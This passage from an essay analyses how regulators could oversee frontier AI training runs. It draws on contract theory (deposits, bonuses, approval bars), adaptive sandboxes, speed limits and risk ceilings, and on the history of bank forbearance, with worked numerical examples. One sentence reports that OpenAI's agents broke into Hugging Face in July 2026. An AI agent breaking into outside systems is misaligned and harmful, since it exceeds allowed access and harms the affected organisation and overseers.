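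Finally, a deposit gives developers another reason to hide incidents. Suppose again that the regulator discovers a quarter of hidden incidents. An incompetent developer that hides everything now has only a 10% chance of losing its deposit, so it applies unless the deposit exceeds 100. An honest competent developer also has a 10% chance of losing the deposit, but it applies only if the deposit is below 90. Any deposit large enough to deter the incompetent developer therefore also deters the honest competent one. To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator would have to add a fine for concealment of three times the deposit.

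It may be better to return the deposit only if the developer passes an independent test. If 10% of careful, competent developers and 40% of incompetent ones fail the test, the original calculation still holds, and a developer can no longer keep its deposit by hiding incidents. People are usually willing to disclose good results. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) describes a setting where a success settles the question and an employer does equally well whether or not it can see the agent's earlier findings. Incidents are bad news, so that result is little reassurance to a regulator that depends on developers to report them.

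### Hidden ability and hidden effort together

The deposit deals with ability and effort at once, but it covers only one stage. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) analyses a longer project, in which an employer hires an agent and has to decide when to stop. At the start, neither side knows whether the project is good or bad, but the agent knows whether its ability is high or low. In each period the agent can work or shirk, and the employer cannot see which. Only work on a good project can produce a success, and an able agent succeeds more often. Each period of work without a success makes the project look worse, so the agent should eventually give up.

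Suppose a success is worth 100 to the employer and each period of work costs the agent 10. The project has a 50% chance of being good. If it is good, an able agent succeeds in 40% of periods and a less able one in 30%. An able agent should work for up to three periods and a less able one for up to two, because after that many failures the expected gain from another period is less than its cost.

More ability does not always justify a longer attempt. An agent that succeeds in 90% of periods on a good project should give up after a single failure, because that failure shows the project is probably bad. Similarly, an excellent safety team's failure to fix a fault is stronger evidence that the fault is hard to fix than a weak team's failure would be.

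If only effort is hidden, the employer can effectively sell the project to the agent. It promises the agent the full 100 for a success and charges an upfront fee of 14.4 for an able agent or 7 for a less able one. The agent receives the whole benefit of its work, so it works for as long as it should, and the fee gives the employer all of the expected profit.

If only the agent's ability is hidden, the employer can pay 10 for each period of work it observes and nothing for success. Neither kind of agent then gains by pretending to be the other, so each accepts the right stopping date.

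When the agent's ability and work are both hidden, neither solution works. The employer cannot pay for work it cannot see, and an able agent could claim to be less able, pay the fee of 7 and keep a profit of 7.4. The employer therefore has to offer bonuses for success. A less able agent has a 15% chance of success, so the employer must offer a bonus of about 67 to persuade it to work for one period. An able agent with the same contract would have a 20% chance and would expect to gain 3.3. The employer has to leave the able agent at least that much profit, or the agent will pretend to be less able.

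| How long the less able agent works | Expected surplus from that agent | Profit the employer must leave an able agent |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Two periods | 7.0 | 5.8 |

If the two kinds of agent are equally common, letting the less able one work a second period adds an average of 1.0 to the surplus, but the employer gives up an average of 1.2 to able agents. The employer therefore stops the less able agent after one period, even though continuing would be efficient. The able agent still works for the efficient length of time. If fewer than about 45% of agents are able, the employer should let the less able ones work both periods. If more than 60% are able, it should not hire the less able ones at all. Halac and colleagues clarified in 2017 that their description of the less able agent's contract assumes the employer hires that agent.

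The employer can write these contracts in two ways. In a bonus contract, the agent pays a fee at the start and receives a reward for success. If people prefer money sooner, the reward rises over time to keep an increasingly pessimistic agent working. In a penalty contract, the agent receives money at the start and pays some of it back for each period without a success, with the largest payment at the end. Halac and colleagues compare this to a publisher's advance, which an author may have to return if they don't finish the book.

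Large penalties also keep less able agents from choosing the able agent's contract, just as a large deposit keeps out incompetent developers. They don't keep able agents from choosing the less able agent's contract, because an able agent can always imitate a less able one by working less. If the agent cannot pay fees or penalties, the employer usually has to stop both kinds of agent too early.

Early stopping is not optimal in every model. *Learning from Failures*, a related model of experimentation followed by production, finds that an employer can also reduce the agent's profit by letting experiments run for too long. So the theory does not show that a regulator should generally be stricter with developers that admit to being less able.

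The result also may not carry over to regulation because the employer stops the less able agent early to avoid paying the able one too much. A regulator that cared only about society's total gain, and could transfer money without waste, would have no reason to do this. In the training example, an incompetent developer should not run any stage, so there is no useful work to cut short. The result would matter more if a mediocre developer's early stages were beneficial and the government was paying for the run or wanted to limit developers' profits.

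### Approval without payments

Regulators often cannot charge deposits or pay bonuses, and can only limit what a company does and decide whether to approve the result. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies a principal who must rely on such limits. The agent has a private estimate of how promising a project is and wants to experiment for longer than the principal does. The best rule is a cutoff that restrains optimistic agents and lets pessimistic ones do as they like.

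Suppose a pessimistic agent would stop after four months when the principal would prefer two, and a very optimistic agent would stop after 14 months when the principal would prefer 12. If the principal sets a deadline of eight months, the first agent still stops at four months, which is two months too late, and the second has to stop at eight, which is four months too soon. The principal accepts both errors because an agent that could extend its own deadline by claiming to be optimistic would always do so. The deadline can still respond to evidence (Guo calls this a sliding deadline), since a success makes the project look better and justifies more time.

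Who controls the testing also matters. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) describes work by Henry and Ottaviani (2019) that compares arrangements giving the regulator or the company authority over research and approval. Both sides start with the same beliefs and see the same results. A developer that controls the tests will aim for the lowest reputation that wins approval, as in the earlier example where the developer chose its own test. If the regulator can commit to a bar of 0.75 instead of 0.6, each approval is worth 0.75 to society. But a developer that pays for its own tests may give up if the bar is too high.

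McClellan works out how a regulator should handle this, with drug approval as the main example. The regulator announces its approval rule in advance, and the company can abandon its trials at any time. The best rule starts with a fixed bar. If the results become so poor that the company is about to quit, the regulator lowers the bar just enough to keep it testing. The bar never rises, and it falls further only if the evidence reaches a new low. If the evidence falls below a certain point, the regulator lets the company quit.

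Lowering the approval threshold after bad results can be better than losing the project. Suppose the probability that a product is good has fallen to 0.3, approval requires 0.8, and the company will give up at 0.2. If the evidence arrives in small steps, the company has a 1 in 6 chance of approval. Approval is worth 10 to the company, so it quits now if the remaining tests cost 1.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises its chance to 1 in 5, which makes further testing worthwhile. With the payoffs from the training example, an approval at 0.7 is still worth 0.5 to society. The drawback is that projects that go through long trials are more likely to be approved by mistake.

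If the company privately knows how good its product is likely to be, the regulator may offer it a fast track. A company that claims to be optimistic gets a lower bar at first, but if its results fall to a set level, the bar rises above the ordinary one. Suppose a truly optimistic company has an 80% chance of passing before the bar rises, and a pretender has a 30% chance. If the bar does rise, their chances of approval are 20% and 10%, which makes their overall chances 84% and 37%. If the ordinary route offers them 60% and 45%, the optimist chooses the fast track and the pretender chooses the ordinary route. The fast track works like a deposit, except that the company risks losing lenient treatment instead of money.

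Both parts of this policy suit audits and pre-release tests better than live training. During live training, lowering the standard after bad results would encourage a probably incompetent developer to keep doing damage. The policy also requires the regulator to keep its promises. McClellan thinks it is reasonable to expect this of a drug agency, which handles many products and would lose companies' trust if it broke them, but a regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer cases.

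Two other models add to these doubts. In *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026), weaker applicants gradually drop out while the decision-maker waits for evidence, but the decision-maker is worse off if it sets a deadline it cannot commit to. In *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang), a biased agent sees the evidence privately, so the principal faces a trade-off between how much the agent learns and how promptly the decision reflects what it has learned.

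### Testing first and deciding on release later

Guerreiro and colleagues apply staged approval to AI. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users. Developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator about how much harm the system will do to society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are.

A tax or liability rule would normally make developers pay for the harm they do. Suppose a release would earn a developer 10 but might cause harm of 100. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%, while the developer puts it at 5%. If the developer must pay for any harm afterwards, it expects to pay 5 and releases the model, although the regulator expects a net loss of 10. An overconfident developer would misjudge a deposit in the same way. If the company cannot pay for all the harm, liability works even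 less well and fails even when both sides agree about the risk.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A high enough tax would prevent the release in this example, whatever the developer believed. It is harder to get developers to do the right amount of testing. A larger test is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. Optimistic developers want larger tests because they underestimate the harm and expect the AI to be worth releasing afterwards. In one version of the model, a developer that sees twice as much benefit from testing, relative to the harm, as the regulator does wants to test on four times as many people. If the regulator thinks 40,000 users is right, this developer would choose 160,000.

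No single tax rate per user will lead developers with different beliefs to choose the same test. The regulator could charge optimists more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the limits directly. If the uncertainty is small, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it permits a test on a limited number of users, looks at the results, and then either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the paper's model wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of limited testing, though Anthropic chose that limit itself.

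This policy beats a tax that charges the same amount for each user, but a tax with sudden jumps, such as one that confiscates all revenue above the limit, could achieve the same result. The paper also evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, so the policy may work poorly if those beliefs are wrong. If a release cannot be reversed, testing has no value in the model, and the regulator should either allow or forbid the release outright.

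The test also does not sort developers into good and bad, which matters more to a regulator judging competence. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator honestly disagree about a model's effects and that neither fully understands them. They accept that liability may work well where developers know much more than the regulator and the two mostly agree about the risks. Liability could therefore work when a developer knows more than the regulator about its own competence, but only if the developer judges itself accurately and can pay for the harm.

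### Rules as bets

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use the idea behind the deposit in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that companies whose models comply with the rules can expect to recover the fee and others cannot.

Suppose the fee is 15 and a company that passes a test can earn up to 250. A company whose non-compliant model has a 6% chance of passing by luck expects to earn 15, which only just covers the fee, while a company whose model has a 50% chance expects to earn 125. Companies that know their models will fail have no reason to enter, so the regulator does not have to prove that any model is unsafe.

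Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if mixing non-compliant models never produces results that look compliant. Suppose a rule requires at least 70% accuracy on each of two tasks. One model scores 95% on the first task and 50% on the second, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random scores 72.5% on both tasks and passes. In one of the paper's experiments, a regulator that tested separately for three forbidden patterns of results gave a valuable licence to a company that mixed all three.

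The regulator can prevent this by also forbidding every mixture of non-compliant results, but it will then exclude some companies that comply. The problem is likely to arise when a rule lists separate requirements, as safety rules usually do. A limit on one average, such as the incident rate, avoids it. The scheme also relies on companies knowing how their models will perform, so overconfidence would weaken it, just as it weakens the deposit.

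### Which models apply to training

None of these models describes a frontier training run. Those of Guo and of Halac and colleagues come closest, because their principals must decide when to stop work already under way. The two AI papers concern systems that developers have already trained, so neither policy as written would restrain a training run.

| Work | What the agent may know privately | What the regulator or principal controls | Decision |
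|---|---|---|---|
| Halac and colleagues | Its ability and its effort | Fees, bonuses, penalties and an end date | Stopping a project under way |
| Guo | How promising it thinks the project is | A cutoff for stopping | Stopping a project under way |
| Henry and Ottaviani | Nothing at the start | Depends on who has authority over research and approval | Approving a product |
| McClellan | How good the product is likely to be | The bar for approval, which can change | Approving a product |
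| Guerreiro and colleagues | How harmful it expects the model to be | The size of the test, then approval or withdrawal | Releasing a trained AI model |
| Singh and colleagues | How its model will perform in tests | An entry fee and licences | Letting a trained AI model into the market |

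## Limits that do not rely on the developer's private knowledge

Deposits and menus work only if developers judge their own competence fairly well. A regulator that doubts this can instead limit how far or how fast development goes, whatever the developer believes. The MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo work out the best such limits in two papers, and Gan examines in recent work how much safety a regulator could promise by slowing development. In all three works, the unknown is the technology or the usefulness of safety research, and none includes an incompetent developer.

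### The adaptive sandbox

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that keeps raising the level of a new technology and cannot lower it again. As it does so, the firm learns more about whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing than the regulator to take risks, for example because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned, what it will learn later or how much extra risk it would accept, so it wants the rule that gives society the best average result in the worst of these cases.

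The best rule is called an *adaptive sandbox*. The regulator works out where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It sets a hard limit at that point and neither taxes nor subsidises further development below the limit. The limit can rise or fall, but only when the regulator's own information changes.

The training example can illustrate this if its numbers depend on whether the technology is safe rather than on whether the developer is competent. Suppose the first stage is worth +2 to society if the technology is safe and −3 if it is dangerous, and the second is worth +2 if it is safe and −9 if it is dangerous. The regulator thinks there is a 65% chance that the technology is safe and does not expect to learn more. The first stage is then worth 0.25 on average and the second −1.85, so the regulator sets the limit at one stage. The firm receives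 all of the benefit but bears only half of the harm.

| What the firm learns privately | Average value to society with the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| During the first stage, it discovers 20% of dangerous technologies | 0.25 | −0.97 |
| Before it starts, it discovers whether the technology is safe | 1.30 | 2.60 |

With the limit, society gets at least 0.25 in every row. It gets more when the firm has good information, because the firm doesn't start if it knows the technology is dangerous.

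A voluntary stop below the limit is bad news about the technology, but it should reassure the regulator about the firm's decision. This firm refuses the first stage only if it thinks the chance of safety is below about 43%, whereas the regulator would refuse below 60%. Because the firm tolerates more risk, the regulator would agree with its decision to stop if it saw the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the firm learns. The regulator therefore has no reason to encourage the firm to continue.

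A tax on the first stage could improve the firm's choices if the regulator knew the firm's share of the harm. A tax of 0.6 would make this firm stop at exactly 60%. But a firm that already bore all of the harm would value the first stage at only 0.25 on average, so the same tax would make it abandon a worthwhile stage. A subsidy leads to the opposite mistake. If the regulator paid the original firm 1 for completing the first stage, the firm would go ahead even if it privately saw only a 15% chance of safety, even though the stage would then lose society 2.25 on average.

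Other rules can do as well as the sandbox in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sandbox does at least as well as any of them in every case, and better in some, as long as the alternatives don't switch back and forth between penalising and rewarding development. These alternatives reward the firm for continuing towards the limit, which makes it less responsive to bad news. In an earlier version of the paper, where the regulator also valued revenue, Koh and Sanguanmoo combined the limit with a fixed entry fee and no further tax on development.

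Financial regulators already use similar rules. In 2015 the UK's regulator proposed a sandbox in which firms could test new products for six months before seeking full approval. By 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some version of one. These sandboxes limit how long a trial lasts, how many customers it has or what kinds of product it covers. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a ten-year review by the legal scholar H. Allen, who criticises regulators for becoming cheerleaders for the firms they had admitted. In the model's terms, those regulators were subsidising development inside the limit. An AI regulator that publicly backed a developer's run could make the same mistake.

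### Weak optimism

The second row of the table shows the danger that the hard limit guards against. The firm discovers a fifth of dangerous technologies during the first stage and stops if it finds a problem. If it finds none, its estimated probability that the technology is safe rises from 65% to 70%. The second stage is then worth slightly more than zero to the firm, so it continues, even though the stage is worth −1.31 to society at the same estimate. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term *weak optimism* for this case, in which the firm becomes confident enough to continue but the regulator would still want it to stop.

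In this case a little learning is worse than none, because a firm that learned nothing would have stopped after the first stage. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a broad class of rules without a hard limit, weak optimism is the worst way for a firm to learn. Under weak optimism, each step without bad news makes the firm just confident enough to take the next one. The firm therefore develops a safe technology fully, but it also continues developing a dangerous one until it discovers the danger, which may be very late.

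This pattern is plausible when harm is rare and severe. A training run without a catastrophe is only slight evidence of safety, but that may be enough for an eager developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman's view that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Their result shows that the public cannot rely on this learning when the firm alone decides how much confidence is enough, but it does not show that the learning is useless.

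They also suggest that weak optimism may explain why some AI scientists warn of serious dangers but continue their work. That behaviour has other possible explanations, such as competition or a belief that someone more careless would take their place, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

The difference between the firm's and society's attitudes to risk does not have to be large for society's worst-case loss to grow without limit. In one example, the regulator taxes each unit of development at a constant rate, and society's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. If the firm's is 1.6, society's worst-case loss levels off as the technology becomes more powerful. If it is 1.4, the loss keeps growing without limit. The example assumes that a dangerous technology can reduce people's consumption almost to nothing. A hard limit would be much less important for a technology whose damage had a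 modest upper bound.

### A limit that the regulator has no reason to change

A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where it would do better by switching to another rule. McClellan's approval rule is not time-consistent, because the regulator has to keep promises that it may later regret.

With an adaptive sandbox, the regulator has no reason to change the limit in response to the firm's behavior alone. If the firm stops early, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, so the regulator gains nothing by offering better terms and the firm can't win concessions by stalling. If the firm reaches the limit and asks to go further, the regulator can't tell whether the firm has excellent evidence or is only weakly optimistic, since the firm would ask in either case. The regulator therefore keeps the limit until it has new evidence of its own.

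If the technology has only a finite number of levels, no other rule with the full worst-case guarantee is time-consistent. Every alternative involves promising the firm some reward for continuing. Once the firm is under way, the regulator would rather cancel that reward so that a firm with bad news would stop. The proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society.

New evidence can justify a higher limit. Suppose the regulator can test the technology after the first stage, and that 90% of safe technologies and 30% of dangerous ones pass. A pass raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that the technology is safe from 65% to 85%. The second stage is worthwhile if that probability is above about 82%, so the regulator allows it. If the technology fails the test, the limit stays at one stage. The firm's private assurances don't affect the limit, but the firm can benefit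 from helping the regulator run a better test.

How much the sandbox sacrifices therefore depends on how well the regulator can learn. In drug trials, regulators can see most of what the company sees if it reports its results honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo think AI is more opaque because nobody knows how much today's models reveal about future ones. They suggest that regulators may need to pay for their own evidence instead of waiting for it to emerge from development.

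### A cap on speed

The sandbox limits how far a technology can go, but it does not account for time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes a second model that does. In this model, the firm and the regulator can learn by doing, as the technology advances, and by waiting, as time passes. Learning by doing risks an irreversible step towards something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

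Suppose the technology from the previous example brings benefits or harm in each of two years, and again has a 65% chance of being safe. At the first level, it is worth +2 a year if safe and −3 if dangerous. At the second level, it is worth +4 a year if safe and −12 if dangerous. The best cap depends on where the regulator's information comes from.

| What reveals the truth by the second year | Cap in the first year | Cap in the second year | Average value over both years |
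|---|---|---|---|
| The passage of time | No development | Second level if safe, none if dangerous | 2.60 |
| Reaching the first level | First level | Second level if safe, first level if dangerous | 1.80 |
| Nothing | First level | First level | 0.50 |

In the first row, starting immediately would reduce the total to 1.80, because a dangerous technology could not go back to zero. In the second row, waiting would be a mistake because the regulator would learn nothing from it.

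The paper's first theorem covers a rule of this kind, an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator caps the level that the technology may reach, and it adjusts later caps as its own evidence changes. This rule gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may learn and however much more risk than the regulator it will accept. A firm that moves more slowly than the cap allows can still hold back if bad news arrives. If the firm thinks that option is worth the delay, the more risk-averse regulator benefits too. The second theorem shows that, with a finite number of levels, this is the only time-consistent rule that offers the full guarantee.

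The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time, so neither a small trial nor a rapid expansion would reveal it. People can also develop safeguards over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to technologies that may become safe while the regulator waits, but are less likely to do so once they have reached a large scale.

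They argue that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

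### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for development

Limiting the pace of development does not guarantee a particular level of safety. Gan examines whether a regulator can promise both a *risk ceiling* (a maximum chance of catastrophe in any month) and a *development deadline* (a maximum delay). The deadline reflects the fear that a rival would catch up. Both ideas draw on proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that suggested capping this risk at 1% a month for each frontier company.

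In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. The regulator does not know how much protection a month of safety research produces.

Gan's numerical scenario runs from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, even if the developer stopped there. Bringing it below the ceiling would mean halving the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan uses as a baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety,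 so the developer needs at least

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

That fits within the 30 months available. But if research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both becomes impossible when productivity falls below about 57% of the baseline. The regulator therefore cannot guarantee both unless it can set a lower bound on how productive safety research will be.

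The developer also needs computing power to build the more capable models, so 57% may not be enough. Gan proposes a plan that works at 69% or above. The developer does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety. Gan does not know whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

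At 69% of baseline productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe at the baseline, and the chance would be higher at the lower productivity. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the baseline, it could use a plan with seven and a half months of initial safety research. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of the value, and the chance of catastrophe at the baseline would be 8%.

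Nobody has measured these inputs, which are mostly judgements by the AI Futures Project, including the 75% risk, the 18 months and the year before a rival catches up. Gan derived the baseline productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgements, that a system of safety cases could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed that this system would work like a 12-month pause and calculated that, to achieve the reduction, a month of research would have to remove about 8% of all later danger.

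Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with much lower median forecasts of the risk, at 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower risk does not change the 57% and 69% figures, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If development at full speed took 36 months, those figures would fall to 50% and 59%, while the loss of services would rise from 13% to 43%. The plan also relies on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, the plan would need productivity above the baseline.

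The general argument is more reliable than the figures. A rule that fixes how a developer divides its computing power also fixes the development dates, so the risk depends on how well safety research works, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and makes the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, keeping to the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the baseline, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Slowing down can even be harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that gives customers and safety research fixed minimum shares of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

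### The price of ignoring what developers know

A limit designed for the worst case restricts able developers as much as unknown ones. In the first table, a firm that knows its technology is safe still has to stop after one stage, and society loses 2 each time. Since the technology is safe 65% of the time, the average loss is 1.30.

Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the sacrifice cannot be very large. If the regulator learns quickly, it will soon raise its limit for a safe technology, and if it learns slowly, looser rules risk enormous losses. The second half of this argument holds only if the regulator is very unsure how firms learn and how much risk they will take. A regulator that knew its developers well could do better on average with a deposit or a menu. But asking firms what they know cannot improve the worst case, because in the worst case they know nothing extra.

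The guarantee also requires the firm to read its evidence correctly. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for some mistakes, such as short-sightedness or wrong expectations about what the firm will learn later, at least when the regulator is not learning. But an incompetent developer may misunderstand the evidence it already has, in which case a hard limit still caps the damage but no longer guarantees a benefit. If a firm read its evidence exactly backwards and ran the first stage only when the technology was dangerous, society would lose 1.05 on average, instead of gaining at least 0.25. Without the limit, the firm would run both stages and the average loss would be 4.20.

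In the original training example, the developer gains 10 from permission whether or not it is competent. It would therefore always train up to the limit, whatever it privately knew. The guarantee would still hold, but society would do no better than the best the regulator could achieve by choosing the stopping point from its own information.

Every limit must also apply to something the regulator can measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo give existing thresholds on training compute as an example of a limit on quantity. A regulator can count chips, but training runs that use the same amount of compute may pose very different dangers. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, then after two years a fixed cap would allow a model that would originally have needed four times the cap. A compute cap also applies equally to a well-isolated run and one whose agents can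 reach the internet, although that difference may reveal more about the developer's competence than the amount of compute does.

The regulator could limit several things at once, such as computing power, internet access and the number of agents working together. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their guarantee extends to such limits if the regulator is not learning. Gan's ceiling applies to the danger itself, which avoids the problem in principle, but assessors would have to estimate a monthly chance of catastrophe that nobody can yet measure well. Rules that reserve computing power for safety research have a different weakness, because outsiders may find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research.

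### Raising the limit with a developer's record

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not link their limit to a developer's record, but a regulator that observed the record itself could. In an earlier example, a developer that started with a reputation of 0.7 had to stop after one clean stage, because its reputation had risen only to 0.78, too low for a large stage worth +2 or −9. The regulator could instead let it run a second small stage, worth +2 or −3. If that stage is also clean, the developer's reputation rises to 0.84 and it can run the large stage. An incident in either small stage would end the run.

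This also gives a competent developer a reason to be careful. With the developer's payoffs from the original example, care is worthwhile in both small stages. A limit that applied equally to everyone would not reward care.

The weakness is that the developer can now influence the information used to adjust the limit. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator's evidence arrives as the technology advances, and the firm cannot tamper with it. Suppose instead that incompetent developers hide half of their incidents without the regulator realising. After two apparently clean stages, the regulator believes the reputation is 0.84, but the true figure is about 0.75. It allows the large stage expecting an average gain of 0.24, but society loses 0.78 on average. If the regulator accounted for the hiding, the developer would need six clean stages instead of two.

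The limit should therefore rise only on evidence that the regulator or an independent evaluator has collected. Honest developers would benefit from better monitoring, because they could earn a higher limit sooner. Gan's model illustrates the possible benefit. It treats the productivity of safety research as a general fact, but a developer's skill presumably affects it. If evaluators could show that a particular developer's research was at least as productive as the baseline, rather than 69% as productive, the loss of services needed to keep both promises would fall from 13% to 4.1%.

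The limit remains time-consistent only if the regulator waits to raise it until the evidence justifies doing so. If the regulator promised the large stage after one clean stage, as a reward for good behaviour, it would have to allow that stage at a reputation of 0.78, when the stage loses 0.44 on average. It would then want to break its promise, and a developer that foresaw this would have less reason to take care. A new company would have to build its record from the beginning, even if its staff were as able as those of an established rival.

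## The regulator's own incentives to wait or to stop too soon

The example has assumed that the regulator wants only what is best for society. Real officials also have careers and agencies to protect, which can lead them to wait too long or stop too soon. Research on banking suggests that regulators are slow to stop a company they have already approved, while research on drug approval suggests that they are slow to approve something new. A regulator of training runs could make both mistakes at different points in the same run.

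### Why regulators delay closing banks

Boot and Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, argue that a bank regulator that wants to look skilled will close too few failing banks. The public does not know how well the regulator monitors banks, and a closure suggests that the regulator let the bank get into trouble. If the regulator waits, the bank may recover without the public learning that it was in trouble. Leaving a failing bank open in this way is called *forbearance*.

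The regulator in the training example faces the same temptation. After an incident, the developer's reputation falls from 0.7 to 0.37, so its second stage would lose about 1.2 and the regulator should halt the run. But if the public does not know about the incident, a halt would reveal that the regulator had trusted the wrong developer. If the run continues, there is only a 29% chance of another incident that might expose the mistake. A regulator that cared only about its reputation would therefore continue the run unless the public would blame it at least 3.5 times as much for a second incident as for the halt.

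Even a regulator with no reputation to protect may fail to carry out its threats. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) studies a regulator that cannot commit in advance to closing banks that take too much risk. Once a bank has taken the risk, closing it may do more harm than leaving it open. The bank can foresee this, so the threat does not deter it. The same thing happens in the training example when the developer's reputation is above 0.857. The regulator then does best to forgive one incident, so the developer has no reason to take care.

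Forbearance is also more likely when many banks are in trouble together. *Too Many to Fail* (2007), a Bank of England working paper, finds that when many banks fail, a regulator does best to rescue some or all of them. If several developers relied on the same faulty containment software, a regulator might similarly hesitate to halt them all.

### When a closure would harm other banks

Forbearance can be the right decision. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, model a regulator that has no selfish motives and licenses two banks, one after the other. A good regulator is more likely than a bad one to choose sound banks, but nobody, including the regulator, knows which kind it is. If it closes the first bank, depositors may lose faith in its judgement and refuse to use the second, even though the two banks have nothing in common except their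 regulator. Depositors give up on banks too easily from society's point of view, because they receive only part of the value a bank creates.

Suppose that 90% of the banks a good regulator licenses are sound, compared with 50% for a bad one, and that depositors think there is an 80% chance their regulator is good. If both kinds of regulator detect the same share of unsound banks, closing one lowers the depositors' estimate to 44%. If good regulators detect 90% of unsound banks and bad ones detect 30%, the estimate falls only to 71%, because catching an unsound bank is also a sign of skill.

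In the model, the regulator should leave an unsound bank open if doing so loses less than the second bank would contribute. That can happen when the regulator's reputation is middling. A highly trusted regulator can close the unsound bank without scaring depositors away from the second, while a regulator with a very poor reputation chooses banks so badly that the second is not worth protecting.

Forbearance protects confidence only if it is secret. Morrison and White point out that depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British bank, after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency support in 2007, while HBOS and RBS received secret loans and suffered no run. This is weak evidence, because there were only three banks and they differed in other ways. In Morrison and White's model, depositors who expect the regulator to hide bad news are also less willing to use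 banks in the first place, so openness is better when the regulator's reputation is poor.

Halting one training run could similarly damage confidence in other developers that the same regulator had approved. Suppose two other developers each have a reputation of 0.9, so that a stage by either is worth 1.5. Halting a developer with a reputation of 0.37 might lead legislators to stop all three. Letting that developer continue would do less harm than halting it if the chance of that overreaction were above about 39%. But if an incompetent developer's stage loses 98 instead of 3, letting it continue loses about 61 on average, and the other two developers should not be running either. The argument for letting a developer continue therefore fails where governments fear a catastrophe. Secrecy would also be dangerous, because other developers would not learn about flaws they might share.

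### The savings-and-loan crisis

The best-known case of forbearance involves American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* reports that 441 thrifts were insolvent on their own books at the end of 1986, and another 533 had little or no capital left to absorb losses. The federal insurer closed or otherwise dealt with only 48 thrifts in 1987 and 185 in 1988.

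The insurer's finances collapsed in the meantime. Curry and Shibut report that it was $6.3 billion short at the end of 1986. Two years later it was $75 billion short, according to an estimate by Congress's auditor quoted in *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990). Some of the increase came from earlier losses that lax accounting had hidden.

In all, 1,043 thrifts had failed by the end of 1995. Curry and Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Delay caused only part of this cost, because many thrifts would have lost money even if regulators had closed them promptly.

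The crisis only partly supports Boot and Thakor's theory. The insurer had to repay depositors whenever it closed a thrift, and Congress was slow to provide the money. Regulators also examined thrifts too rarely to know how bad their condition was. But officials did find it hard to admit mistakes. L. William Seidman, who led both the FDIC and the agency that cleaned up the failed thrifts, later called having to admit that the government had badly underestimated the problem "the most politically unacceptable action of all".

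A regulator that halts a training run has no depositors to repay. It would therefore not share the thrift insurer's financial reason to wait unless the law made it compensate the developer, but it would still share the insurer's reputational reason.

### Rules that force regulators to act

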